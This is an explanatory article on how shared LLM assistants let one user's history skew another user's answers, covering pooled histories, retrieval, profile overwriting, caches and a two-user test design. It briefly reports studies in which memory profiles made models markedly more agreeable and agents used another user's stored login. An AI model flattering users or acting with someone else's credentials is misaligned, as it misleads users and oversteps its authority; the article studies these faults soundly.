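# Persona drift in shared LLM assistants: when one user's history shapes another user's answers

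## What persona drift between users is and why it matters

Persona drift between users is a fault in shared AI assistants where one person asks a question and gets an answer that fits someone else. Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026) report an example in *AFA*. A rock music fan asked an assistant about clothing style, and the reply mentioned "pastel hair colors and floral-inspired makeup". Another user had talked earlier about dyeing hair for Easter, and the assistant kept a single running record of what both users said, without noting who said what. The rock fan was the asker, the person whose request the assistant was answering, and the hair-dyer was the other user, whose history influenced the answer.

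Neither user was a real person. The researchers paired characters from a synthetic dataset and alternated their questions to imitate two residents talking to one device. They chose this exchange to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault happens. But the fault recurred in their test, where only 35.7% of the answers from the shared record leaned towards the right user more than the wrong one, compared with about 61% when the assistant loaded each person's own profile and history.

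### How an earlier conversation gets into an answer

The large language model (LLM) behind an assistant ordinarily keeps nothing from one request to the next. When the assistant appears to remember something, its software has added that information to the text the model receives with the new question. The maximum length of this text is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that some recent windows hold more than a million tokens, while the 38 students in its study each used about 34,000 tokens in two weeks of ordinary chatting. At that rate, a million-token window could hold more than a year of one person's conversations, or about three months of conversations from a family of four.

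The simplest thing to put in the context window is the conversation history, the record of past turns. This works well with a single user because "I" always means the same person. When several people talk to the assistant and the record doesn't mark who wrote each turn, it becomes a pooled history, and "I" means whoever was speaking at the time. Only the content of the turns then distinguishes the rock fan from the person who dyes their hair.

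Many assistants also keep material outside the window. A memory store holds past turns, summaries or facts. A profile is a stored description of one user's traits, preferences and circumstances; papers often call it a persona. Before each answer, the software selects stored items that look relevant and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. Al-Ratrout and colleagues' system adds the three closest items, and using five or eight brought no significant improvement.

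"Closest" has an exact meaning here. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists multiplied together (the length being the square root of the sum of the squares). A result of 1 means that the two lists point the same way, and a result near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an answer with the embedding (1, 2), an asker's profile with (2, 1) and another user's profile with (1, 3):

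Answer and asker's profile: (1×2 + 2×1) / (√5 × √5) = 4 / 5 = 0.80
Answer and other user's profile: (1×1 + 2×3) / (√5 × √10) = 7 / 7.07 = 0.99

This answer is closer to the wrong person's profile. Al-Ratrout and colleagues use the same calculation to choose what to retrieve and to score the finished answers against profiles, and it does not depend on who said what. If the rock fan asks about style, and the only mention of appearance in a pooled store is another user's talk about dyeing their hair, the search will return that.

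### What counts as drift

Researchers already use the term "persona drift" for a different problem. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use it to describe a model that slips out of its trained character as a helpful assistant during a conversation and starts to behave in harmful or bizarre ways. In persona drift between users, the assistant's own manner may stay the same while its answer moves towards another user's profile and away from the asker's. Al-Ratrout and colleagues call this failure persona confusion.

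Persona drift is different from blandness. In another of their examples, the owner of a coffee shop asks how to organise workshops on traditional crafts. Without a profile, the assistant suggests working with local artisans and finding a suitable venue. With the profile, it suggests inviting artisans to hold the workshops in the coffee shop. The first answer is bland and less useful, but it would suit anyone. If a touring musician with no premises had received the second answer, that would have been drift. The difference matters to builders because switching off all memory removes drift but leaves answers bland.

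Drift is different from disclosure, in which one user learns something private about another. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people who share LLM accounts, 30 of whom admitted to looking at other people's chats. One of them learned this way that a brother had gastroenteritis. This was disclosure without drift, because the assistant had not given anybody a wrong answer. Drift can also happen without disclosure. Suppose one member of a couple has told the assistant about a tight budget, and the other, who has money to spend, asks for holiday ideas and gets only campsites. The asker learns no fact about the partner and may suspect nothing, yet the answer is wrong for them. A filter that searches answers for other people's names and secrets would not catch this error.

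The hair-colour case is partly an error of attribution and partly a breach of information boundaries, since a flatmate could probably guess who had been dyeing their hair. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts these problems in separate categories, which seems right even though a single bad answer can belong to both.

### How people come to share an assistant

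A kitchen smart speaker is the obvious example of a shared assistant, because anyone in the room can talk to it without logging in. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) describes a new generation of home AI that can retain conversations, infer household patterns and adapt to individual family members. Earlier systems often just waited for a command. Daniel Zhang, chief of staff at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Axios that the unit AI affects is often the family, more than the individual user.

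*Google Home's latest update tackles one of voice control's biggest annoyances* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 update lets Gemini for Home keep track of a conversation for up to 15 minutes, so that people can ask a follow-up question without explaining the context again. In a shared kitchen, several people could speak to the assistant in that time. Unless the software ties the context to a voice, it will treat a second person's "and what about tomorrow?" as a follow-up to the first person's conversation.

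Chen and colleagues found similar arrangements in care settings and vehicles, where one assistant serves people with different histories, preferences and goals. In their home example, residents who like different temperatures control the heating through the same assistant.

Shared accounts are a less visible route to persona drift. A personal subscription comes with one login and one profile, and people share the login. Song and colleagues surveyed 245 people in Korea who do this. They most often shared with family members (45%), followed by friends (26%) and coworkers (23%), and 8% shared with strangers. The average account had about three users, though roughly a fifth of respondents did not know how many people used theirs. Money explains much of this sharing, as 36% of account owners and 47% of other members split the fee, some of them through a company that sells places in a subscription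 to people who never meet. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and university forums, and excluded anyone who did not share, so the figures do not show how common sharing is.

Song and colleagues studied etiquette and privacy, and did not check whether answers were tailored to the wrong person. In one of their interviews, though, a design student described noticing that a co-user, a mathematician, stated a field of study before asking anything. The student began giving a name and subject first too, so that "personalization could work for me as well". The student was manually identifying who was asking, which the software had failed to do.

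In families, sharing can be more deliberate. Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, interviewed twelve families about using ChatGPT separately and together, and sorted them into six types, from sceptical to independent, partly by how much control the parents kept. Some parents inspected their children's histories, screened their prompts or supervised them. The study is about supervision, so it doesn't count misdirected answers either. Joint use also complicates the definition of persona drift, which assumes that one particular person is asking. When a parent and a child ask a question together, they may want an answer that draws on both profiles.

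Recommendation systems had this problem before chatbots did. In *Top-N Recommendation for Shared Accounts*, Verstrepen and Goethals (2015) observed that standard recommendation systems assume one person per account and fail when a whole family shops through the same account. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) similarly notes that film suggestions for an account used by two dissimilar people may suit neither.

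### How much research there is

Chen and colleagues' scoping review maps the research on assistants that were organised around one user and came to involve other people. They searched for work published between January 2022 and September 2026 and included 58 studies, of which 53 were from 2025 and 2026 and just over half were preprints.

From these they extracted 118 "risk instances". A risk instance is the smallest traceable case in which such an assistant came to involve another person and an identifiable risk followed. Twenty were errors of attribution or turn-taking. The original study provided empirical evidence for 17 of those, and the other three rested on argument alone. Fifty-two were breaches of information boundaries, a category that includes disclosure.

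Even the 20 cover much besides persona drift, including assistants that interrupt and assistants that respond to a remark one person made to another. Chen and colleagues cite four studies, including the one by Al-Ratrout and colleagues, on the specific failure in which one person's history produces the wrong personalisation for someone else. The direct literature is therefore thin, and it is very recent.

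The counts reflect what researchers have chosen to write about, and one study alone contributed eight instances. Chen and colleagues warn that the counts do not measure how often harm occurs or how severe it is. Workplaces and other organisations account for 31 instances, shared accounts and shared conversations for 8, health and social care for 7, households for 6 and cars for 1, but the low count for cars does not mean they are safe. A builder can conclude from the review that the failure is real enough for several groups to have studied it independently, but cannot use the counts as a rate in a risk assessment.

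### What is at stake

A drifted answer does more harm when the right answer varies more from person to person and when the asker can't tell that something is wrong. The time it takes to boil an egg is the same for the whole family, so drift matters little there. Clothing advice does vary, but a rock fan who hears about floral makeup will probably notice the mismatch and ask again.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues open their paper with a graver, hypothetical example: a grandmother asks a shared assistant about her medication, and her grandson's earlier questions about games shape the reply. Perhaps only the tone would suffer. But suppose the grandson had once mentioned that he takes no regular medicines, and the grandmother now asks whether a common painkiller is safe for her. An answer that assumed she takes no regular medicines would sound sensible and personal, and she would have no way of noticing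 that the assumption came from someone else's history. Memory stores are designed to keep first-person statements about health like the grandson's. This is a reason for care rather than a finding, because none of the twelve scenarios in their dataset is medical.

Profiles can also change an answer in ways that have little to do with facts or tastes. Jain and colleagues, at MIT and Penn State, had 38 participants use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without material from those conversations. To measure agreeableness, they used another model to check whether the advice included any criticism of the user's conduct.

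The largest increases in agreeableness came from memory profiles, which are short descriptions distilled from the conversations. Agreeableness rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the conversations themselves but showed no significant change with a profile. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either. Results for these models may not carry over to current ones.

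Each history in the study belonged to one person, so the study did not cover shared devices. It does provide evidence that a stored profile can change the verdict in a piece of advice as well as its details. The study did not test what happens when the software loads the wrong profile, but if the same effect holds, someone who asks for a frank opinion about a family quarrel could get one skewed to fit how another member of the household sees themselves, possibly the person they quarrelled with. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe quotes Ashia Wilson, one of the senior authors, as willing to bet that the effect of context extends "well beyond sycophancy", the researchers' term for excessive agreement and mirroring.

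Explanations of political topics, by contrast, moved towards a participant's views only when the model could infer those views accurately from the conversations. Forty-five percent of participants rated Claude Sonnet 4's inference of their views as at least somewhat accurate, compared with 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini. A pooled history from two people who vote differently would contain contradictory evidence, and these results do not show whose views, if anyone's, the answer would reflect.

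Some models became more agreeable even when the added text was a synthetic conversation that contained nothing about the user. The increase was 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another person's history can therefore change an answer without pulling it towards that person's profile, so a test of a shared assistant has to show the direction of the change as well as the change itself.

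## Finding where an assistant merges its users

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and a kitchen assistant. Ana is vegetarian. Ben grills steak most weekends and often asks the assistant about it. When Ana asks what she should cook on Saturday, the assistant suggests a ribeye with pepper sauce. At some step between receiving Ben's questions and answering Ana's, the software stopped keeping the two users' information separate.

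An assistant can merge its users in at least six places, and the answer alone doesn't show which. An auditor needs logs of the exact text the model received, the items the memory search returned, and the changes made to the profile. If one user has mentioned something distinctive, such as cooking over cherry wood, the auditor can search the logs for "cherry wood" to see where the phrase appears. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out merging, because a summary can drop the phrase but keep the preference.

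### Writing, reading and answering

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, model an assistant with shared memory as three functions. Let S stand for everything the system has kept, u for the user, x for the request, y for the reply and a for any action the assistant takes, such as switching on an oven. After exchange number t, a write step W updates what the system keeps:

S(t+1) = W(S(t), u, x, y, a)

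When a later request arrives, a read step R picks out some of the kept material, z, and the model f answers from the request and that material:

z = R(S, u, x)
(y, a) = f(u, x, z)

The running history, the memory store, the profile and any summaries are parts of S. R may simply copy in the latest turns from a running history, while for a memory store it is a search.

The most important variable here is u, the asker's identity. It appears in all three functions, but software for one person doesn't need it because its value never changes. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) notes that single-user designs typically drop it for this reason. That leaves W(S, x, y, a), R(S, x) and f(x, z), which work well until a second person starts talking to the assistant.

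Suppose Ana and Ben make the same request in the same words at the same moment. An assistant without u receives identical inputs, so it is equally likely to give either of them any particular answer. If the right answers differ, its chances of being right for Ana and for Ben can't add up to more than 1. If they ask equally often, it is right at most half the time, however good the model is. Real assistants can do better because people rarely phrase things identically and wording can reveal who is asking, though it helps less when requests are shorter.

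Ben's steak can reach Ana through stored material only if both the write and the read go wrong. The write has to put Ben's words into a shared store without a usable record of whose they are or when they apply, and the read has to return them for Ana's request without checking. If the write step kept personal tastes out of the shared store, the search couldn't find Ben's. Ana would also be protected if the read step excluded anything not marked as hers, though she would get a generic answer. *No Attacker Needed* doesn't state that both steps must fail, but this follows from the model.

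A database may have a column for the owner's name that the search neither filters on nor passes to the model. The column then has no effect on how the assistant answers Ana's request, though an auditor could mistake it for a safeguard.

It matters when a stored statement applies, as well as whose it is. In an example from *No Attacker Needed*, one user explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, the agent keeps that reading, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong figure. A statement can also be misapplied within one person's own record. If Ben says that he is cooking for six this Saturday, that is only true for one evening. Labeling the stored item with his name would keep the assistant from applying it to Ana, but the assistant could still wrongly apply it to Ben a week later.

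### One "user" in the prompt

Before a chat model reads a conversation, software formats the messages using a chat template, which marks each piece of text as system instructions, the user's turn or the assistant's turn. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the standard template has one role for all human users. Some templates add a role for the developer, but this doesn't distinguish one user from another.

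A template could give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces that the researchers evaluated offered this. Instead, they wrote the names into the text of a single user turn in three formats: a phrase with "says", a name with a colon, and XML tags. Results on a test of who may see which information were stable across the three. Users can therefore share a role without being merged, as long as the software keeps their names in the text. If it leaves the names out, turns from two people appear in the logged input with the same marker and no name.

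The running history makes this worse with every turn. If Ben asked about a ribeye twenty minutes ago, his question is just above Ana's, and both appear as the user's. The text reads as if one person asked about steak and now wants an idea for Saturday, so a ribeye is a sensible suggestion. A better model might make the same suggestion more confidently. Al-Ratrout and colleagues used this arrangement to represent a conventional assistant in their test.

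An auditor can check for this route by starting a new conversation while leaving the saved memories and the profile in place. If the steak disappears, it came from the running history. If it is still there, Ben's influence comes from something the assistant has stored.

### The memory search

Next, the software searches the memory store for the three turns closest to Ana's question. The similarity scores here are illustrative:

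| Who said it | Stored turn | Similarity to Ana's question | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | What goes with steak on a Saturday night? | 0.62 | Yes |
| Ben | How long should I grill a ribeye? | 0.58 | Yes |
| Ben | Six people are coming to dinner. How much beef do I need? | 0.55 | Yes |
| Ana | I'm vegetarian. What can I use instead of chicken? | 0.51 | No |

Ben's turns rank first because they are about planning a meal, as is Ana's question. Ana's turn about being vegetarian, which should have decided the answer, ranks fourth and is left out. Returning four items would include it, but the model's input would then contain three turns about beef and one about being vegetarian, with nothing to show that the last one is Ana's.

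Turns from whoever talks most are also more likely to be retrieved. Suppose a store holds forty turns about food, thirty from Ben and ten from Ana, and similarity favours neither of them. The chance that all three results are Ben's is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or about 41%, compared with about 1% for Ana. So the person who uses the assistant least is the most likely to get answers based on somebody else's turns, even if everyone talks about the same topics.

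The direct sign is a returned item that the asker did not write, so the log needs to record who wrote each item. In the code, the sign is a search call that takes the question and the number of results but no owner. Some systems check the owner only after choosing the top three results. In Ana's case, that check would discard all three, and her answer would be bland instead of shaped by another user's history, which can look like a separate bug.

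### Profile updates that overwrite

A profile can go wrong when the software updates it. In Al-Ratrout and colleagues' system, a model reads each new turn and extracts any personal attributes. The software adds these to the profile, replacing any old ones they contradict. The rule is reasonable there because each person has a separate profile. If someone changes jobs, for example, the new job should replace the old one.

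When people share a login, the same update rule wrongly treats differences between them as one person's changes of mind. For example, Ana mentions on Monday that she is vegetarian, and the profile records it. On Wednesday Ben asks how to grill a ribeye. The software infers that the user likes steak, finds that this contradicts "vegetarian" and replaces the entry. When Ana asks a question on Thursday, the model receives it along with a profile that describes a steak eater.

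When an assistant merges two users into one profile, the change log shows an attribute switching back and forth. For example, if the log records the user becoming vegetarian every Monday and giving it up every Wednesday, the profile probably describes two people. The finished profile doesn't reveal the merge, because it is short and consistent even though it is wrong for one of them. If the system keeps no change log, the auditor can't rule out this fault by reading the profile.

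*GroupMemBench* traces such behaviour to two assumptions in current memory systems, the software that extracts, stores and retrieves facts for LLM agents. It argues that five of these systems, MemGPT, Mem0, A-Mem, HippoRAG and Hindsight, all grew out of conversations with one person. According to the paper, these systems use the user ID only to separate one data store from another. The ID doesn't affect what they extract from a message or how they rank search results. They also settle conflicts by overwriting older statements, so they can't keep both views when two people disagree.

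The criticism of user IDs should be applied carefully to a home, because *GroupMemBench* is about workplace group chats, where the assistant has to draw on what everyone said while remembering who said it. Ana and Ben mostly need their food preferences kept apart, and separate stores would do that well if the software knows who is speaking. With a shared login, they both have the same ID, so the design only separates their household from other households.

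The opposite fault is to add new statements without reconciling them with old ones. In the *GroupMemBench* tests, Mem0 kept obsolete statements alongside new ones and correctly answered fewer than one in twenty questions about changed decisions. Yet the paper describes Mem0 as adding, updating and deleting facts, so documentation doesn't reliably show how a memory system handles conflicts. Giving the system two contradictory statements and then reading its memory store is a safer way to find out.

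With appending, Ana and Ben's profile would list both "vegetarian" and "likes ribeye medium rare". Which entry reaches the model may depend on how the question is phrased. A question about the grill might bring up the ribeye entry, and one about replacing chicken might bring up "vegetarian". The auditor would see two contradictory entries that are both current, and answers that switch when the question is reworded. Appending is the less harmful of the two faults because Ana's statement still exists and someone can label it as hers later.

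### Summaries and caches

Summaries save space by replacing many turns with a few sentences. Al-Ratrout and colleagues' system keeps a person's last ten conversations in a temporary table, has a model summarise them, stores the summary permanently and clears the table. If the ten conversations came from two people sharing a login, the summary might combine accurate details about each into a description that fits neither: "The user enjoys grilling, prefers vegetarian food and is planning a dinner for six."

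An auditor should compare summaries with their source turns before the system deletes the turns, looking for sentences about "the user" that combine facts from two people. Once the turns are gone, nobody can separate those facts. Recognising the speaker when a request arrives doesn't prevent this merging. Chen and colleagues warn that information can lose its link to its owner later, when software summarises it, stores it, retrieves it or combines it with somebody else's.

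A cache can give one user another user's answer without involving the model. It stores earlier results for reuse and looks them up by a key. If the key is only the text of the question, and Ben asked last week what to cook on Saturday, Ana's identical question can return the answer the assistant wrote for Ben. Keeping separate histories and profiles doesn't prevent this, because the software returns the cached answer without checking them.

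Chen and colleagues describe a related case from a study by Sanjib Kumar Sen and Bozhen Liu. Two people ran the same LLM application on a cloud server in separate sessions, but the sessions shared a Redis cache (a widely used, fast data store) that did not distinguish between them. The application was designed for one user on one machine. The study is about data leaks, so applying it to personalised answers requires a small inference.

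An unusually fast answer with no matching model call in the log indicates a cache fault. If the cache matches exact wording, changing one word in the question will make the fault disappear. Inspecting the cache key will show whether the cache is at fault, because the key should include something that identifies the user whenever the answer depends on who is asking.

### What training adds

These are all faults in the software around the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the model's training makes them worse, because it also assumes one person with one set of aims.

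Training a chat model usually includes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises on example requests and replies, and training raises p(y | x), the probability of the example reply y given the text x. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a single score r(x, y). The scores predict how often people will prefer one reply to another:

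share preferring reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

Neither formula contains u. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of raters prefer a steak recipe to a lentil recipe as an answer to "What should I cook on Saturday?" The best-fitting scores then put steak ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for every user, including Ana. Only x can change that lead, so the lentil recipe can score higher if x contains Ana's statement that she is vegetarian. But if x contains a pooled history full of Ben's beef dishes, little in the model's training would lead it to treat some of that history as another person's.

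This argument is based on how models are trained. Yang and colleagues did not test it by training one model on single-user conversations and another on multi-user ones. They compared each model's performance with several people and with one, and the results were mixed. When the requests were compatible, none of four models did better with one person's request alone than with several people's. When the requests conflicted, removing the other people raised accuracy by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and by about 6 for GPT-4o-mini, made no clear difference for GPT-5.2, and lowered it by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

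Results were more consistent for scheduling meetings. When one organiser spoke for everybody, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models, so keeping track of separate people seems to be hard in that task. But every request in these experiments came with a name attached, and the tasks concerned instructions, permissions and calendars. The experiments show how models handle people they can tell apart, which is an easier problem than Ana's.

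Newer models also handle conflicting instructions from different people better. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62% when instructions conflicted, while GLM-5.3's fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. Newer models probably still train mostly on single-user conversations. If so, they can largely overcome that handicap when the text identifies who is speaking. For someone building an assistant, adding missing speaker names is a more promising first step than changing the model.

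### Why short requests are most exposed

People shorten their requests as they get used to whoever is listening. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PEC-Home*, built a simulated smart-home dataset around this habit, with 1,780 dialogues and 1,424 personas. In each dialogue, a resident asks for the same thing four times, with less detail each time. The resident might first ask for the bedroom air conditioner at 26 degrees from ten o'clock, then leave out the room, then ask only for something comfortable, and finally ask the assistant to take care of the air conditioner.

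In one part of the dataset, three randomly chosen personas form a household and have their own preferred settings. In another, a person's preferences change with the conditions in the home. The researchers counted how often a model produced exactly the right device commands. These are the results for GPT-4o, with and without a search that returned three items from past commands:

| What the request still contains | Household, no history | Household, with retrieval | Changing preferences, with retrieval |
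|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 55.99% | 93.07% | 91.57% |
| No room | 5.06% | 92.70% | 88.34% |
| No room, action or setting | 1.03% | 76.05% | 61.24% |
| Only the device | 1.31% | 55.71% | 50.70% |

Short requests are risky, as the household columns show. When a request names only the device, GPT-4o almost never succeeds without the history, and replacing the history with a worked example barely helps (1.40%). Nearly every correct answer to such a request depends on what the search returned. If the search returns another resident's command, nothing in the request can correct the error.

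"The usual temperature" is this kind of request. If Ana likes 19 degrees and Ben likes 23, they can ask for it in the same words. Their requests then have the same embedding and the same similarity to every stored command, so the top-ranked command sets the temperature for both. Ana could have avoided the ribeye by asking for a vegetarian dinner. The design student in Song and colleagues' interviews began each session with a name and a subject to guard against the same problem.

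The fall from 93.07% to 55.71% doesn't measure how often the assistant confused residents. Accuracy fell by about 41 points on changing preferences, slightly more than the 37 points here, so short requests are hard even when the difficulty is one person's habits. Shan and colleagues also examined 100 errors by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They attributed 38 to ignoring the history, 39 to a missing or wrong room, and the rest to problems with settings. They had no category for using the wrong resident's preference, so any such errors were counted under the other categories.

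It is also unclear whether the software searched only one resident's history. *PEC-Home* describes storing all commands and the resulting operations in a database and looking up the three closest, with no mention of a filter by resident. Yet the paper's formal definition of the household task calls for choosing one resident's history first. The paper is good evidence that short requests depend on history, but only suggestive about whose history the models used.

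Short requests are a better test for auditors, because an assistant that has completely merged its users can still answer correctly when a question includes all the details it needs.

### Which causes researchers have tested separately

The routes with the best evidence are retrieval from a shared store and a shared running history. *No Attacker Needed* tested each in a different agent, running the same later task with and without an earlier exchange by another user. In both agents, the earlier exchange changed the outcome in more than half of the runs. Each route can therefore cause cross-user contamination, in which something one user said in good faith, and the system kept, harms another user's result. The researchers designed the earlier exchanges to be capable of causing errors, mostly using working conventions such as how to round a figure, so the results don't measure how often a taste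 for steak would carry over. They also can't show which route is worse, because the two agents did different jobs.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues measured drift between people's profiles, but their comparison changes two things at once. The assistant with the pooled history had no profile to work from, while the assistants that did better had both separate histories and the right profile. The gap could come mostly from the histories or mostly from the profiles.

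The evidence on profile extraction, overwriting and summarising is less direct. *GroupMemBench* compared whole memory systems, and a plain keyword search over the original messages beat four of the five. That fits the researchers' view that these systems lose track of speakers while processing messages for storage. But the systems could also be losing dates, details or the order of replies, because they differ from keyword search in many ways. For caches, the Redis case shows that the fault occurs in real software, but not how common it is.

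The role of single-user training is still an inference from how training works. The effect of leaving names out of the prompt is also an inference, because Yang, Zhu and colleagues varied how they wrote the names but never removed them. None of these papers reports an experiment that compares answers from one pooled history with and without speaker labels. A builder with logs could run one with little work by taking a history that contains both Ana's and Ben's turns, making a second copy with the right name added to each turn, and asking the assistant what Ana should cook on Saturday given each version.

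## Setting up a test with two alternating users

A tester can find out whether an assistant answers Ana according to Ben's history by running an interleaved test, in which two users with known profiles take turns asking one assistant questions. The tester then works out which user each answer suits. Al-Ratrout and colleagues published a procedure for this that a builder can mostly follow.

Few ready-made alternatives to this test exist. *μ-Bench* (2026), a test for voice assistants with several users, surveys recent multi-speaker benchmarks, many of which measure turn-taking, interruptions or when to stay silent. *Trail* (2026) includes a smart-home memory dataset of 14,906 turns, but each of its 100 homes has only one user.

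### The procedure in order

The tester first chooses profiles and pairs the users. Al-Ratrout and colleagues picked 15 pairs with distinct profiles from the test split of PAT, their synthetic dataset. They don't report how they judged distinctness, so anyone repeating the test needs to set a rule, such as an upper limit on the cosine similarity between the two profiles.

Each user has ten questions, and the later ones follow up on that user's earlier ones. The two users alternate, starting with user A, so each pair takes twenty turns and fifteen pairs take 300. This order makes the test demanding because the latest turn in a pooled history always belongs to the other user. The first question in each sequence has no history, so 15 of the 300 turns can't show any drift from history.

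The tester then fixes the conditions. Al-Ratrout and colleagues used GPT-4o as the answering model and compared three:

- Pooled history with no profile. The software doesn't identify the asker, and both users share one mixed conversation history.
- Separate history with a fixed profile. The software loads the asker's own history and an onboarding profile that never changes.
- Separate history with an updating profile. The user starts with the same onboarding profile, and the software revises it after each exchange.

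In the two conditions with separate histories, the software always identified the asker correctly, so the results don't cover mistakes in recognising people.

Everything else should stay the same across conditions, including the model version, the instructions, the number of retrieved items and the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies between runs. Al-Ratrout and colleagues don't report their temperature. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) set theirs to zero for a related test of shared memory. They also listed their replication tasks and the wordings in a file before the first run, which keeps a tester from choosing the favourable ones afterwards.

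The model version matters because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o in its API on 14 January 2027. After that, a tester can repeat the method only on a different model, and should run every condition on that model instead of comparing one new score with the published ones.

The tester records each answer with the asker's name, the exact text the model received and the profile at that moment, because an updating profile may change by the next turn. Between pairs, the tester has to clear everything the assistant has stored, or it will carry over to the next pair.

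### Where the profiles and questions come from

PAT contains 58,289 question-and-answer turns for 133 profiles and 12 scenarios, such as travel planning, job interviews and emotional support. Its users are several steps removed from real people.

Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 character descriptions of at least five sentences each for *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) then had crowdworkers play these characters in Multi-Session Chat, a set of conversations of up to five sessions each. The workers were not allowed to discuss their real selves. They only pretended that hours or days passed between sessions, and a different worker could take over a character for the next session.

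Al-Ratrout and colleagues selected some of these conversations and had GPT-4o extract a profile of each speaker under six headings: demographics, career, values, decision-making style, preferences and emotional triggers. They gave each profile to a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which wrote 40 linked questions per scenario and then the reference answers. The model had the profile when it wrote these answers, so they are already personalised, which complicates the scoring.

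Synthetic users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike in style. They gave complete information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than with people.

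Complete questions would make a drift test easier too. PAT's questions are also written in advance, so its users can't react to a bad answer. In a real conversation, if the assistant suggested a ribeye to Ana, she would probably reply that she doesn't eat meat, and her correction would become part of the history.

The two users in each pair are also strangers. If they knew each other, Ana might ask for a steak recipe for Ben's birthday, and steak would be the right answer. Two unrelated characters have no reason to ask about each other. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) similarly notes that the users in this test talk to the assistant independently and never share a conversation.

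These omissions bias the result in different directions. Complete questions probably reduce drift, while distinct profiles and constant alternation probably make it more visible. PAT scores can show that one design does better than another, but not how often drift happens in a home.

### Separating the history from the profile

Because the published comparison changes the history and the profile together, it can't show which of them improved the answers. A two-by-two design adds the two missing combinations:

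| | No profile | Asker's correct profile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled history | Published | Missing |
| Separate history | Missing | Published |

The difference between the rows gives the effect of separating the histories, and the difference between the columns gives the effect of the profile. If separating the histories helps a lot without a profile but hardly at all with one, the two effects interact, and the tester should report the effect of separation with and without a profile instead of an average.

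Two other results from Al-Ratrout and colleagues offer weak evidence about the answer, but they conflict. In one run, the assistant started without an onboarding profile and built one from conversation. After 20 turns it attributed only 41% of answers correctly, compared with about 60% when it had an onboarding profile from the start. If that run kept the histories separate, the onboarding profile accounts for most of the gain. But in a test with one user at a time, and so no other user's history to mix in, giving GPT-4o a fixed profile barely changed how many of the profile's words appeared in its answers (0.301 without it, 0.305 with it). The two results use different measures and can't replace the missing cells.

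The cell with a pooled history and the correct profile is especially useful to a builder because it shows whether a good profile can make up for a badly kept history. So and colleagues found a comparable effect with stored logins. When an agent's memory held another user's login instead of the asker's, two models each used it in 31 of 35 runs. When the memory held both logins, one model used the wrong one once and the other never did. But a login is either right or wrong for an account, whereas Ben's taste for steak could still influence an answer that takes Ana's profile into account.

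Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, found that other users' preferences can interfere with an agent's work even when the software labels whose preferences they are. They tested agents on tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, and all the agents could look up their own user's preferences. One model, Qwen 3.6-27B, had a success rate of 25.9% when it could also retrieve other users' preferences, compared with 29.1% when it couldn't. The other three models also did worse, but by smaller amounts.

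The effect of a profile may also depend on how much history there is. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei et al., 2026) used a model to compare answers written with and without a short user profile. The model chose the answer written with the profile in 50.2% of comparisons when there was no earlier dialogue, but in only 41.2% when there was some. The profiles covered broad traits such as age group and region, so a detailed onboarding profile might do better. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume that a correct profile always improves an answer.

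Both missing cells are easy to build. For pooled history with the correct profile, the tester leaves the profile lookup on and turns off the filter that restricts the history to the asker. For separate history with no profile, the tester leaves the filter on and removes the profile from the model's input. By the last turn of a sequence, a pooled history holds nineteen earlier turns and a separate one only nine, so length alone could make the answers differ. Retrieving the same number of items in every cell largely avoids this problem.

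### Two controls

The first control is a fresh session, in which the tester asks the same question with no history or profile to see what the model would tell anybody. If the model suggests a ribeye for Saturday in a fresh session, a ribeye in the pooled condition is no evidence of Ben's influence. When So and colleagues ran a control of this kind 500 times, the agent never acted in another person's account, so they could attribute the misuse they saw in other conditions to the memory. The tester has to check that the session is fresh, because a new chat window may still load saved memories or return a cached answer.

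The second control is a swap test, in which the tester asks the same question as each user. The tester saves the assistant's stored state, asks "What should I cook on Saturday?" as Ana, restores the saved state and asks again as Ben. Without the restore, Ben's answer could be affected by Ana's question and answer, which the assistant may have stored. If the assistant tells the two users apart properly, Ana gets a vegetarian dish and Ben may get steak. If it has completely merged them, it receives the same input both times, so the answers should differ only by chance.

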